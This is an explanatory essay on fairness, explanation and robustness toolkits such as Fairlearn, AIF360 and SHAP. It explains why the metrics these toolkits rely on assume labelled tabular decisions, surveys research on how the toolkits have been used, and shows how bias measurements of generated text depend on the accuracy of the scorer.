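# Why responsible-AI toolkits built for tabular machine learning transfer poorly to generative models

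## What the toolkits do and what they assume

A responsible-AI toolkit is a software library that measures or changes a machine-learning model's fairness, explainability or robustness. Most of the well-known ones date from around 2018 and were designed for tabular machine learning. A tabular model takes a row of data, often about a person, with the same named columns every time (such as age, income and years of schooling), and predicts a label or a number. The standard examples came from lending, hiring and criminal justice. Generative models, which produce text or images of no fixed form, came into wide use later. How well the older tools work on them depends on what each tool needs in order to run and what its results mean when applied to a generative model.

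The fairness toolkits include Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft and is now a community project; AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), from IBM; Aequitas, from a public-policy centre at the University of Chicago; and the What-If Tool, from Google. The usual explanation tools are SHAP, LIME and IBM's AI Explainability 360 (AIX360). Robustness here means how well a model performs when someone tampers with its inputs or training data, and the best-known library for testing it is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), also from IBM.

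### What a fairness toolkit takes in

In the usual notation, X stands for the features, the columns the model predicts from. A is the protected attribute, a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that the test uses to group people. Y is the label, the recorded correct answer, and Ŷ is the model's prediction.

Measuring fairness doesn't require the input features, X. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) describes the library's main instrument, a class called MetricFrame, which takes a column of true labels (Y), a column of predictions (Ŷ) and a column of "sensitive features", the library's term for protected attributes. It splits the rows by group, computes an ordinary performance measure such as an error rate for each group, and reports the differences or ratios between groups. The calculation is the same whether the model's inputs are spreadsheets, X-rays or essays. Fairlearn's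 *Frequently asked questions* says the project has "not (yet) looked at" image and text data, but that the metrics work for any classification or regression algorithm, whatever its data. "Tabular" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the limit, at least for this part of the library, which needs a Y and a Ŷ to compare in each row.

AIF360 builds the same demand into its data format. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset object that holds features, labels and protected attributes together. One central version of it allows a single label per record, with two possible values, favorable and unfavorable. A favorable label gives the recipient an advantage, such as getting a loan, getting a job or not being arrested. The user also specifies which group is privileged. Most of the metrics for models then compare two such datasets, one with the true labels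 and one with the predicted labels. The first release offered 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias, but left unstructured data such as free text to a possible later class. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) reports IBM's advice that AIF360 suits only allocation or risk-assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes.

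Aequitas comes from public policy, where an agency can usually act on only a few of the cases it knows about. The model scores every case, and the agency acts on those with the highest scores. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) ties the choice of metric to how the intervention affects the people selected. If it can hurt them, like a housing inspection that ends in fines, the auditor should look at false positives. If it helps them, like housing assistance, wrongly passing people over (false negatives) matters more.

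The What-If Tool lets users experiment with a model's inputs. In one example from *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019), a neural network predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The user picks one person, changes the capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 and reruns the model. The score rises from 0.336 to 0.991 and the prediction flips. The tool can also find the most similar person who received the opposite prediction. This function needs tabular data because, for numeric columns, it measures similarity by dividing the gap between two people by the column's standard deviation across the dataset.

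### Three definitions of group fairness

A group fairness metric measures how a model's decisions or errors differ across groups. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dozens of such metrics into three families by which variables must be statistically independent (written ⊥) of each other.

Demographic parity requires the prediction Ŷ to be independent of the group A (Ŷ ⊥ A). For a yes-or-no decision, the selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), must be the same for every group a. The definition does not use the true outcome Y, so checking it does not require knowing who should have been selected. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* measures a model's departure from parity as the highest group's selection rate minus the lowest, or as the lowest divided by the highest.

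Equalized odds requires the prediction to be independent of group given the true label, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. The probability of selection, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y), must be the same for every group a, both among people whose true label is positive (y = 1, the true positive rate) and among people whose true label is negative (y = 0, the false positive rate). A looser version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

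Calibration swaps Y and Ŷ in the condition, requiring Y ⊥ A | Ŷ. For a model that gives a score S between 0 and 1, the share of people with a given score who are truly positive, P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a), must be the same in each group. A stricter version also requires that share to equal the score, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 in each group are truly positive.

These definitions can conflict. Saleiro and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that when actual positives are more common in one group than in another, a calibrated score cannot also give both groups equal false positive and false negative rates unless it predicts perfectly. Choosing a definition therefore often means choosing which kind of unfairness to tolerate.

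### A hiring example

Suppose a firm uses a model to shortlist applicants from two groups. Each group has 500 applicants, of whom 200 are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 180 | 140 |
| Unqualified and selected | 30 | 15 |
| Selection rate | 42% | 31% |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.05 |
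| Qualified share of those selected | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Qualified share of those rejected | 0.07 | 0.17 |

To run the test, the firm gives the toolkit 1,000 rows with three entries each: qualified or not, selected or not, A or B. The selection rates differ by 11 percentage points and their ratio is 0.74. The "80% rule", a cut-off that Aequitas supports, requires a ratio of at least 0.8, so the model fails.

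It fails equalized odds too, with a gap of 0.20 in the true positive rate and 0.05 in the false positive rate. AIF360's average odds difference is the mean of those two gaps, here −0.125 for group B relative to group A. A single number is convenient for a dashboard, but it does not show the fact the firm most needs, that 60 qualified applicants in group B were rejected, against 20 in group A.

Strictly, calibration requires scores, and the example has only decisions. The last two rows of the table show the nearest equivalent. Selected applicants from group B are a little more likely to be qualified than those selected from group A, and rejected applicants from group B are much more likely to be qualified than those rejected from group A, as we would expect if group B faces a higher bar. Both groups have the same share of qualified people, 40%, so the firm cannot use the conflict between fairness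 definitions as an excuse. A model that selected 180 qualified and 30 unqualified applicants from each group would satisfy all the definitions.

All of this assumes that the "qualified" column is accurate. Fairlearn's documentation describes a company that trains a résumé screener on its own past job evaluations. If biased managers gave women worse reviews, the labels understate what the women can do, yet the model can still look accurate. The toolkits have had this weakness from the start, so generative models did not cause it.

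Some of the toolkits, including Fairlearn and AIF360, also offer methods for reducing the disparities they find. These methods change the training data, add a fairness constraint during training, or adjust the finished model's outputs. For the invented firm, adjusting the outputs is the simplest. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer does this by setting a separate score cut-off for each group. For instance, it could lower group B's cut-off until the true positive rates match. This works because each decision depends on whether a score passes a cut-off, and the cut-off can be changed.

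### Explanation and robustness

Other tools explain individual predictions, such as why an applicant received a particular score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box. LIME makes many altered copies of one input by removing parts of it, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. One of the paper's tests used a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Relying on such words made the classifier untrustworthy, and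 the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

LIME could thus handle text as an *input* from the start. It does require the model to return a number, which for a classifier is the probability of one class.

SHAP has the same requirement. The method, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses a formula from cooperative game theory to divide the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the features, so that the shares add up exactly to that difference. If the invented firm's average score is 0.37 and one applicant scores 0.80, SHAP might divide the 0.43 difference into +0.30 for experience, +0.20 for a degree and −0.07 for a gap in employment. An explanation that gives each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the output is called feature attribution.

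AIX360 collects eight explanation methods and two metrics for judging explanations. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) organises the methods by who is asking. At a bank, a loan officer may want to see similar applicants whom the bank approved, a rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and an executive wants to know whether the model is reasonable overall. All three questions are about decisions to approve or deny a loan. IBM released another toolkit, ICX360, for language models in 2025. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the natural language these models produce with the label or real number that traditional models produce.

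ART tests how models handle hostile input. A typical attack changes an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the classifier picks the wrong class. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn et al., 2018) makes this precise in three ways. The model chooses from a fixed list of K classes, so a wrong answer is unambiguous. Every component of the input has a minimum and a maximum, such as 0 and 255 for a pixel. A mathematical norm measures the size of the change, so the tester can limit it. The library's robustness metrics mostly measure how large a change it takes to cause an error. ART also covers poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and includes defences such as retraining the model on attacked examples.

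### How a language model produces an answer

A language model receives a prompt, which software has cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step, until an end marker comes up or the text reaches a length limit. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) has a toy case with the prompt "The dog chased" and three candidates scored 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1: "cat" gets a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax. At 0.5 the formula raises "cat" to 0.86, and at 2 it lowers it to 0.50. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46, which do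 not follow from its own scores.)

Each step is a classification problem, with the vocabulary as the list of classes. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token answers. Many of them are good answers to the same question, and no dataset lists which ones are correct.

Repeating a prompt often produces a different answer because the model picks tokens at random. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, does not fully prevent this, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *GYROval* (2026) cites the lab's test of a large open-weight model, in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero gave 80 different completions. The completions became identical only with software whose results do not depend on how the server groups requests.

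How much variation between runs matters depends on what a test measures. When *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same task, the success rate stayed close to 96%, and for 33 of 43 requirements each run gave the same number of valid test cases, though not necessarily the same cases. An average score can stay nearly constant while the wording changes considerably, but a test that checks one answer to one prompt may pass on one run and fail on the next.

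### Three kinds of harm

Fairness researchers distinguish between kinds of harm that a system can do to groups of people. Allocation harm comes from a system that gives or withholds an opportunity, a resource or information. The invented shortlist is one example. Weerts and colleagues cite a real one, a system that was less likely to recommend Black patients than equally sick white patients for a programme of extra care. Quality-of-service harm comes from a system that works less well for some people than for others, such as a computer vision system that makes more errors on images of women with darker skin than of men with lighter skin. Fairlearn concentrates on these two harms, and its metrics fit them well because selection rates can show allocation harm and error rates can show quality-of-service harm.

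Representational harm comes from content that demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group. A language model can cause allocation harm when it ranks résumés, quality-of-service harm when it gives worse answers to people who write in a dialect, and representational harm when it writes stories in which every nurse is a woman. In the last case, there are no applicants and there is no error rate to compute.

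Representational harm needs a clearer definition before anyone can measure it. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue that existing definitions conflate what a system does with its effect on the world. They define the harm as an effect, the further entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, and treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as behaviors that produce it. On their account, a stereotype can be flattering, so a check for negative language will miss some stereotypes. Erasure is even harder to detect because it often consists of what the text leaves out.

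### Six assumptions

The hiring model meets the following conditions, more or less, which is why the toolkits make sense there.

1. A correct answer exists. Equalized odds and calibration need a label for every row. Demographic parity does without one, but it still needs a decision that somebody can count as favorable or unfavorable.

2. Each row has a known group. The protected attribute is a column in the data, filled in before the test begins, and a row stands for one person.

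3. The inputs come from a known population. Fairlearn defines its criteria over a distribution of X, A and Y, and SHAP's starting point is an average over inputs of the same kind. The firm's 1,000 applicants have to resemble the people who will apply next year.

4. The same input gives the same output. When a user of the What-If Tool edits a value and the prediction moves, the edit must be the cause. LIME and ART compare outputs before and after a change in just this way. AIF360 contains a partial exception, a repair method that flips some decisions at random, but it does so with probabilities that the toolkit has itself calculated.

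5. A tester can bound the changes to an input. Pixels and incomes have ranges, and the distance between two values is a number.

6. The use is known. A user of AIF360 has to say which label is favorable, and a user of Aequitas has to know whether the decision helps people or hurts them. A shortlisting model has one job, and the firm that runs it knows what selection means for the applicant.

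## Who used the toolkits, and how well they worked before generative AI

Most public code that uses a fairness toolkit is written to teach the toolkit or try it out. In March 2025, Das and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that used any of 13 fairness libraries, including AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas. They found 1,885 candidates. After they excluded projects that only mentioned a library in a comment, loaded it but never called it, or used an unrelated program with the same name, 204 remained.

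Of those 204 projects, 71% were for learning or exploration, including 45% that were tutorials on reducing bias. The other 60 dealt with real problems: 32 made predictions, 20 analysed data or models, and 8 helped people build or run machine-learning systems.

These shares are rough. The study searched ordinary Python files but not notebooks, which mix code and text and are the usual format for tutorials, so it probably missed many learning projects. But it also excluded real-world projects with only one contributor, which raises the share of learning projects. The study also could not cover companies' private code, where a bank presumably keeps its credit model.

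The real-world projects look much like the examples in the toolkits' own documentation. Credit approval was one of the two most common uses. Other projects predicted how long patients would stay in hospital, whether HIV patients would remain in care, or which businesses would fail. One looked at the fairness of a city's restaurant inspections.

Few of the projects that Das and colleagues describe involved text. One analysed fairness methods for clinical language processing, and another prepared a dataset of comments for training. None of the described projects tested a model that generates text or images, although the search took place more than two years after ChatGPT's release. The number of projects using the libraries has grown, but so has machine learning on GitHub in general, and Das and colleagues concede that the libraries' share may not have risen.

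### What the projects measured and changed

About 83% of the 60 real-world projects used what Das and colleagues call utility metrics, simple measures such as the number of false positives or false negatives that a developer can use to build a comparison. Only 17% directly used a ready-made group fairness metric. No project used an individual metric, which checks whether similar people get similar predictions, or a subgroup metric, which looks at combinations of attributes such as sex and age.

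Even the 83% may make the projects look better than they are, because the utility category is loosely defined. One function the researchers put in it only converts the comment data into another format, and they acknowledge that it has nothing to do with fairness.

One project used AIF360 on records of the London police's use of force. Its author made ethnicity the protected attribute, trained a classifier and computed several group metrics on the predictions. The author then applied reweighing, which changes how much each training example counts depending on its group and label, and computed the metrics again. The toolkit's designers meant people to use it this way. But the label was whether possession of a weapon had been a factor in the incident, and the code sets the value 1 as the favorable outcome. If 1 means that the police recorded a weapon, it is hard to see whom that outcome favors.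 AIF360 cannot detect this kind of mistake, because it computes the same metrics whichever label the user calls favorable.

Of the bias-reduction uses that Das and colleagues counted, about 45% changed the training process, 38% changed the training data, and 17% adjusted the finished model's predictions. The first two approaches need access to the training process or data. Adjusting predictions, the least used approach, needs neither, so it suits people who use somebody else's model.

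The researchers also collected 4,212 posts from the libraries' GitHub pages: 989 reported issues and 3,223 comments. A program grouped the posts by the words they had in common, and the researchers then merged and labelled the groups by hand, which left ten topics. Questions about datasets made up 33% of the posts, requests for opinions 20%, questions about selecting and preparing features 12%, and troubleshooting only 1%. People asked how to use several protected attributes together, or how two metrics differed.

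Das and colleagues conclude that users don't know how to apply the libraries effectively or how to check the results. That is plausible, but the posts are weaker evidence than the percentages make them appear. More than half concern Fairlearn alone, and some come from people building the libraries. For example, one thread filed under opinions is about whether Fairlearn should depend on an outside package or write the code itself, an ordinary programming question that doesn't show confusion about fairness.

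### Which toolkits are still maintained

Fairlearn's documentation includes a comparison with other fairness toolkits, which gives the latest release of each as of June 2026.

| Toolkit | Latest release |
|---|---|
| Fairness Indicators (part of TensorFlow Model Analysis) | 12 June 2026 |
| Fairlearn | 8 June 2026 |
| Aequitas | 3 February 2026 |
| AIF360 | 8 April 2024 |
| Seldonian Toolkit | 30 September 2022 (alpha version) |
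| What-If Tool | 12 October 2021 |

The What-If Tool's last release came out a year before ChatGPT. AIF360, the most popular of the 13 libraries by GitHub stars, had gone more than two years without a release. Fairlearn is actively maintained, but its maintainers have still not looked at images or text. A recent release is therefore weak evidence that a toolkit has kept up with generative models.

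Fairness tools are often abandoned. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, studied about 60 open-source projects. (The paper variously gives the number as 50, 61 and 62.) They trained a classifier on 1,003 GitHub projects whose maintenance status earlier researchers had labelled, then used it to sort the fairness projects. It classified 32% as active, meaning roughly that their code had changed in the past six months, and 63% as inactive. The owners of the remaining 5% had archived them, making them read-only. According to the paper, 53% of the projects became inactive within their first three years. Many other open-source projects are also abandoned, and without a comparable figure for them we can't say that fairness tools do worse than average.

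The researchers found the steadiest activity in projects backed by companies or other organisations outside universities. Active projects also had about 14 more contributors on average than inactive ones. A larger team may help keep a project active, or people may prefer to contribute to projects that are already active.

Attention was moving to newer tools by 2023 and 2024. Activity surged in those years on LangTest, which tests language models, and on Microsoft's SafeNLP. Giskard, another newer tool, had the most stars of any project in the sample. The What-If Tool's popularity had peaked early and then declined.

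The available tools changed more slowly. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of 62 tools, found 52 that support classification and 34 that support regression, the prediction of a number. Only 10 support language models or other language processing. A tool can count in more than one category. About half of the 62 only detect bias, and the rest also try to reduce it. The researchers kept only the top ten search results for each keyword, so they may well have missed some specialised tools for generative models, but the tilt toward classification is too large for the search method to explain.

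### What stars and downloads cannot show

A GitHub star, which people often cite as a measure of a toolkit's success, takes one click and may mean only that someone wants to find the page again. The 13 libraries that Das and colleagues studied had about 4,500 stars in total, according to the counts printed in the paper, but 204 public projects called their code, and 60 of them did so for a real problem. Counting private projects would narrow the gap, but nobody knows by how much.

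Downloads are a closer measure of use, but automatic installations can inflate them. A company's test server may reinstall the same package every time a programmer changes a line of code, and each installation counts as a download. Other software may also install a toolkit because it needs one function. Ten thousand downloads could therefore come from thousands of students or from a few servers. Neither measure shows whether anybody computed a metric, understood it, or changed a model because of it.

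Better figures, such as the number of monthly users, are not public. When Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) tried to select widely adopted tools for *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, they had to rely on indirect signs of use, including more than 20 academic citations, more than 40 copies made by other GitHub users, or integration into a commercial platform. They found no evidence of use for seven of the 27 tools they included.

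### Why practitioners adopt a toolkit

*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 181 practitioners in 15 countries through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Participants answered a standard questionnaire on technology adoption, adapted to fairness toolkits. They rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the toolkits were useful, easy to use and enjoyable, whether colleagues and the organisation supported their use, and whether using them had become a habit. The study then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each factor was linked to the intention to use a toolkit and to actual use, with the other factors held constant.

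The intention to use a toolkit was most strongly linked to the belief that it would improve one's work, with a coefficient of 0.47. (A coefficient of 1 would mean that a rise of one standard deviation in the belief went with a rise of one standard deviation in the intention.) Habit came second at 0.32. The coefficients for organisational support (0.09), ease of use (0.06) and colleagues' opinions (0.01) did not differ significantly from zero. Habit had the strongest link with actual use. The model accounted for 63% of the variation in intention and 41% in use.

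The finding about habit is less informative than it looks, because people who use a toolkit routinely will report both that it is a habit and that they use it often, and participants reported both in the same questionnaire. The survey also doesn't measure how common the toolkits are, because Voria and colleagues deliberately recruited people who already knew about them.

That choice of participants may also explain why ease of use seemed not to matter. A toolkit needs to be easy for people using it for the first time, but not for those who have already learned it.

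### What happened when practitioners tried them

Deng and colleagues recruited people who had encountered fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a fairness toolkit. Of the 41 who responded, 11 completed the study. These 11 had an average of three years of machine-learning experience. Before the session, each participant received data on about 650 secondary-school students in Portugal and built a model to predict who needed extra tutoring. During the hour-long session, they explored Fairlearn and AIF360, picked one, and tried to use it on their own model while thinking aloud.

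The participants made serious mistakes even though this setting was close to ideal for a toolkit. The data came in a table, the decision was whether to give a student help, and sex was one of the columns.

Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by dropping or ignoring sensitive columns. "To make the model fair, I'd rather just remove it before training," one said. None of the seven considered whether other columns might carry the same information. Fairlearn's documentation warns against this, giving the example of postcodes in the United States. They correlate with race, so a model can infer race even when that column is removed. Deleting the column also makes it harder to check later whether the model treats the groups differently.

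A second problem came from the toolkits themselves. Seven participants set out to predict a number, but five of them switched to classification when they saw that Fairlearn and AIF360 supported classification more. One switched because it made Fairlearn's example notebook easier to follow. The switch changes what the model is for. A predicted grade ranks students by need, while a yes-or-no label treats a student just below the cut-off the same as one who is failing everything. Only two participants objected that a toolkit should not determine the question.

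Most participants copied their code straight from the tutorials. Only one tried to reason about what the choice of metric or sensitive feature would mean for the students. Programmers often copy example code, usually without harm, because bad code tends to crash or give an obviously wrong answer. But code with a badly chosen fairness metric still runs and prints a plausible number.

The participants had only just met the toolkits and the session was short, so it would be unfair to blame all of this on carelessness. Several said, though, that they would work the same way under the time pressure of their real jobs. Participants also knew some of their own limits. Several wanted to consult experts on education or law before deciding which features were sensitive, but the toolkits offered no help with that.

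To check how far these observations applied elsewhere, Deng and colleagues ran an anonymous online survey. Fifty-six people completed at least one section, but only 21 finished, so the number of answers varies by question. Of 39 respondents, 32 said they would explore a fairness toolkit to learn concepts and terminology, which fits the large share of tutorials on GitHub. Only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness, and 14 of 24 said they would look for the fastest available solution when a fairness problem came up. The people most interested in fairness were probably also the most likely to answer, so defined processes may well have been even rarer among machine-learning teams in general.

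Participants in the sessions cared a lot about convincing other people. Several liked Fairlearn's dashboard, an interactive display of a model's results for different groups, because it would help them explain a problem to managers who don't read code. Fairlearn's developers have since stopped working on the dashboard, but a separate Microsoft toolkit still includes a version of it.

### Whether the tools made systems fairer

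A practitioner might use a toolkit correctly and still not make the system fairer. Berman and colleagues therefore distinguish a tool's usability (how easily people can use it) from its effectiveness (whether using it causes the intended change). They searched for responsible-AI tools in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, so their review gives a fair picture of what people then knew about the older tools.

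One study chose 27 tools from an initial 243, aiming for variety, and examined them closely along with 37 publications about them. Ten of the 27 were software toolkits. The rest included documentation templates, workshop guides and procedures for outside audits. Most of the evaluations tested whether people could use the tool. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness, and at least three of those were about workshop guides, so there was almost no direct discussion of whether the software toolkits were effective.

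The typical evaluation had one person at a computer use a tool on a well-known public dataset, often criminal records, German credit data or the 1994 US census. This can show whether a tool works under good conditions, but not whether a practitioner at a company can persuade a manager that the analysis is worth the time and then get a team to act on an unwelcome result. People also didn't always understand a tool's output. In one software evaluation that Berman and colleagues quote, almost half of the participants could not correctly interpret what the model was doing from the tool alone.

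Untested toolkits may still work, but testing their effectiveness properly is hard. Ideally, researchers would give a toolkit to some teams and not to others, then compare the fairness of the systems they build. But the software changes from one release to the next, teams change how they work, and researchers disagree about how to measure fairness. Berman and colleagues point out that education researchers run such studies despite similar problems, such as pupils changing schools during a trial. The US Department of Education maintains a clearinghouse that reviews the evidence on teaching methods, but Berman and colleagues knew of no central collection of evaluations for responsible-AI tools.

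They also see a conflict in what developers ask of these tools. Ten of the 11 people in Deng and colleagues' sessions insisted that a toolkit fit easily into their existing work, and many evaluations treat a good fit as a success. Yet responsible-AI tools exist because the usual way of working produces unfair systems. A toolkit that doesn't disrupt developers' routines is more likely to find users, but for the same reason it may change very little.

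## Measuring fairness when there is no correct answer

The invented firm could test its shortlisting model because it had recorded whether each applicant was qualified and whether the model selected them. A request for a reference letter includes neither piece of information. Wan, Pu and colleagues (*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, 2023) asked ChatGPT for letters about Kelly, a 22-year-old female student, and Joseph, a male student of the same age. ChatGPT described Kelly as a "well-liked member" of her academic community and Joseph as a "natural leader".

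A fairness toolkit needs three columns of data to test for such differences. The group, A, is in the prompt. The prediction, Ŷ, would have to be the whole letter, which is several hundred words long. The true label, Y, would be the correct letter for Kelly, but no such letter exists, because two professors who knew her equally well would write different letters and both could be good.

Equalized odds and calibration are undefined without a correct answer, Y. Demographic parity doesn't need Y, but it compares how often each group receives a favorable decision, and a letter isn't a decision. Taken literally, it would require ChatGPT to produce the same range of letters for men and women, so even a difference in pronouns would violate it. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study of OpenAI's own models, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) also say that statistical parity, another name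 for demographic parity, applies only where there is a classification decision.

| Metric | Columns needed | Letter alone | Letter plus a scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Ŷ, A | No decision to count | Computable |
| Equalized odds | Ŷ, A, Y | Undefined | Still undefined |
| Calibration | Ŷ, A, Y | Undefined | Still undefined |

Some requests do have a correct answer, such as "What is 44 divided by 4?", and for those the older metrics keep their meaning.

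### Generate, score, group, compare

The usual repair is to manufacture the missing outcome. A team generates many texts and runs each one through a scorer, which is a classifier, a language model or a human rater that turns text into a label or number. It then groups the scores by protected attribute and compares the groups. (Explanation tools need a similar step, with a function called a scalarizer.)

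In their main experiment, Wan and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia and swapped names and genders so that each biography had a male and a female version. They then asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model, to write a letter based on each version. After removing failed outputs, they had 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca. Three classifiers scored each letter by the percentage of its sentences that were formal, positive or "agentic", meaning that they present the person as someone who leads and takes initiative. The researchers compared the average scores for each gender with a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error.

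For ChatGPT, the t-values were 10.47 for agency, 5.93 for positivity and 1.48 for formality, all in men's favour. Wan and colleagues report all three as significant, but the formality result has a p-value of 0.07 and counts as significant only because they set the threshold at 0.1 instead of the more common 0.05. A t-value also grows with the number of letters, so a large one can come from a small difference. If half of the letters were about women, the agency result corresponds to a gap of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a real difference but one that few readers would notice in a single pair of letters.

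Once the scores exist, Fairlearn's MetricFrame can compare them across groups, but what the comparison means depends on the scorer. No agency classifier existed, so Wan and colleagues had ChatGPT write example sentences and trained a classifier on them. They then used this classifier to test ChatGPT, although it may have learned from those sentences how ChatGPT portrays agency, including any association between agency and men.

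Different measures can also produce different results. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) used published word lists to count agentic words and communal words (those about warmth and cooperation) in German résumés written by language models, and found no broad difference between men and women. The study used newer models, but it also changed the language, the type of document and the scorer, so comparing its result with the earlier one can't show whether newer models are fairer.

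The toolkit will also compute equalized odds if someone fills the Y column. Suppose a team pays people to label the same letters, then enters their labels as Y and the classifier's labels as Ŷ. The toolkit will report true and false positive rates for each group. These rates show how often the classifier disagrees with people about letters for women and for men, so they measure the fairness of the classifier, not of the letters. The team should still run this test, because a classifier that fails it can show a gap even when the letters treat women and men alike.

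### How a scorer can create a gap

Let p be the true share of texts with some property, such as containing a gender stereotype. The scorer catches a fraction TPR (the true positive rate) of these, and wrongly flags a fraction FPR (the false positive rate) of the rest. The rate it reports is the sum of the two:

measured rate = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR

In a hypothetical test, a model writes 1,000 letters for men and 1,000 for women, and exactly 10% of each group's letters contain a stereotype. The scorer correctly flags 80% of the stereotyped letters in both groups. But it also tends to flag letters about women for harmless words like "supportive", so it wrongly flags 8% of the women's letters that contain no stereotype, compared with 2% of the men's.

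| | Men's letters | Women's letters |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with a stereotype | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Letters without a stereotype | 900 | 900 |
| Of these, flagged | 18 | 72 |
| Reported rate | 9.8% | 15.2% |
| True rate | 10% | 10% |

The scorer reports a gap of 5.4 percentage points that does not exist. Its figure for men is nearly right only because it misses 20 stereotypes and wrongly flags 18 letters, and these errors almost cancel. It labels 93.5% of the letters correctly, which most people would consider good. Generating more letters would only make the team more confident that the false gap is real.

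A scorer with the same error rates for both groups cannot create a false gap in this way, but it will shrink a real one. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.02 for both groups, true rates of 10% and 20% are measured as 9.8% and 17.6%.

If the team knows the error rates, it can reverse the formula. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

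true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.098 − 0.02) / 0.78 for the men's letters and (0.152 − 0.08) / 0.72 for the women's. Both equal 10%, as they should. But the correction works only with each group's own error rates. If the team used the scorer's average FPR of 0.05 for everyone, the corrected rates would be 6.4% and 13.6%, and the false gap would grow to 7.2 points.

Estimating the error rates requires enough hand-labelled texts from each group. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a much less accurate scorer, it takes about 200 labelled texts to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points for a single rate, and estimating a gap between two groups that precisely takes more.

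This problem has occurred in practice. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six language models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. An automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims about them. Across 288 answers, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases caught, and 1 is perfect.) But its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one kind of follow-up prompt to 33.3% under another. The groups here were kinds of prompt, not demographic groups, but the same calculation applies to both.

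With only 48 answers per prompt type, that range could be partly chance, so Crayton also compared the prompts on 300 matched cases. The scorer found 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims when the user expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when the user neutrally asked it to reconsider. A second rater put the difference at 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction with both raters. Because the second rater was also a language model, it is unclear which figure is closer to the truth, but a researcher who used only the first rater would have reported an effect that the second did not confirm. Crayton tried the epidemiologists' correction on one of the other comparisons, and the corrected gap could be anywhere from −15 to +20 points.

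The same problem can arise when demographic groups write in different styles. *How AI Fails* (2025) ran a popular toxicity classifier on 10,000 samples each of African American English and standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard American English. These averages are not error rates, and the samples may also have differed in content, so the classifier's bias could be smaller than the gap suggests.

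*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) tested scorers on template sentences that differ only in details such as the person's name. A sentiment scorer's results differed moderately across groups, while a different toxicity classifier showed no meaningful difference. A scorer may therefore treat names evenly but dialects unevenly, so a team has to check it on the kind of text it will score.

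Hiding the group from the scorer only partly solves the problem. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports that after researchers removed names and gendered words from real letters, language models could still identify the applicant's gender with up to 68% accuracy.

### What is the scorer supposed to find?

The worked example assumed that 10% of the letters really contained a stereotype. Until someone decides what counts as a stereotype, there is no true rate, and "false positive" has no meaning.

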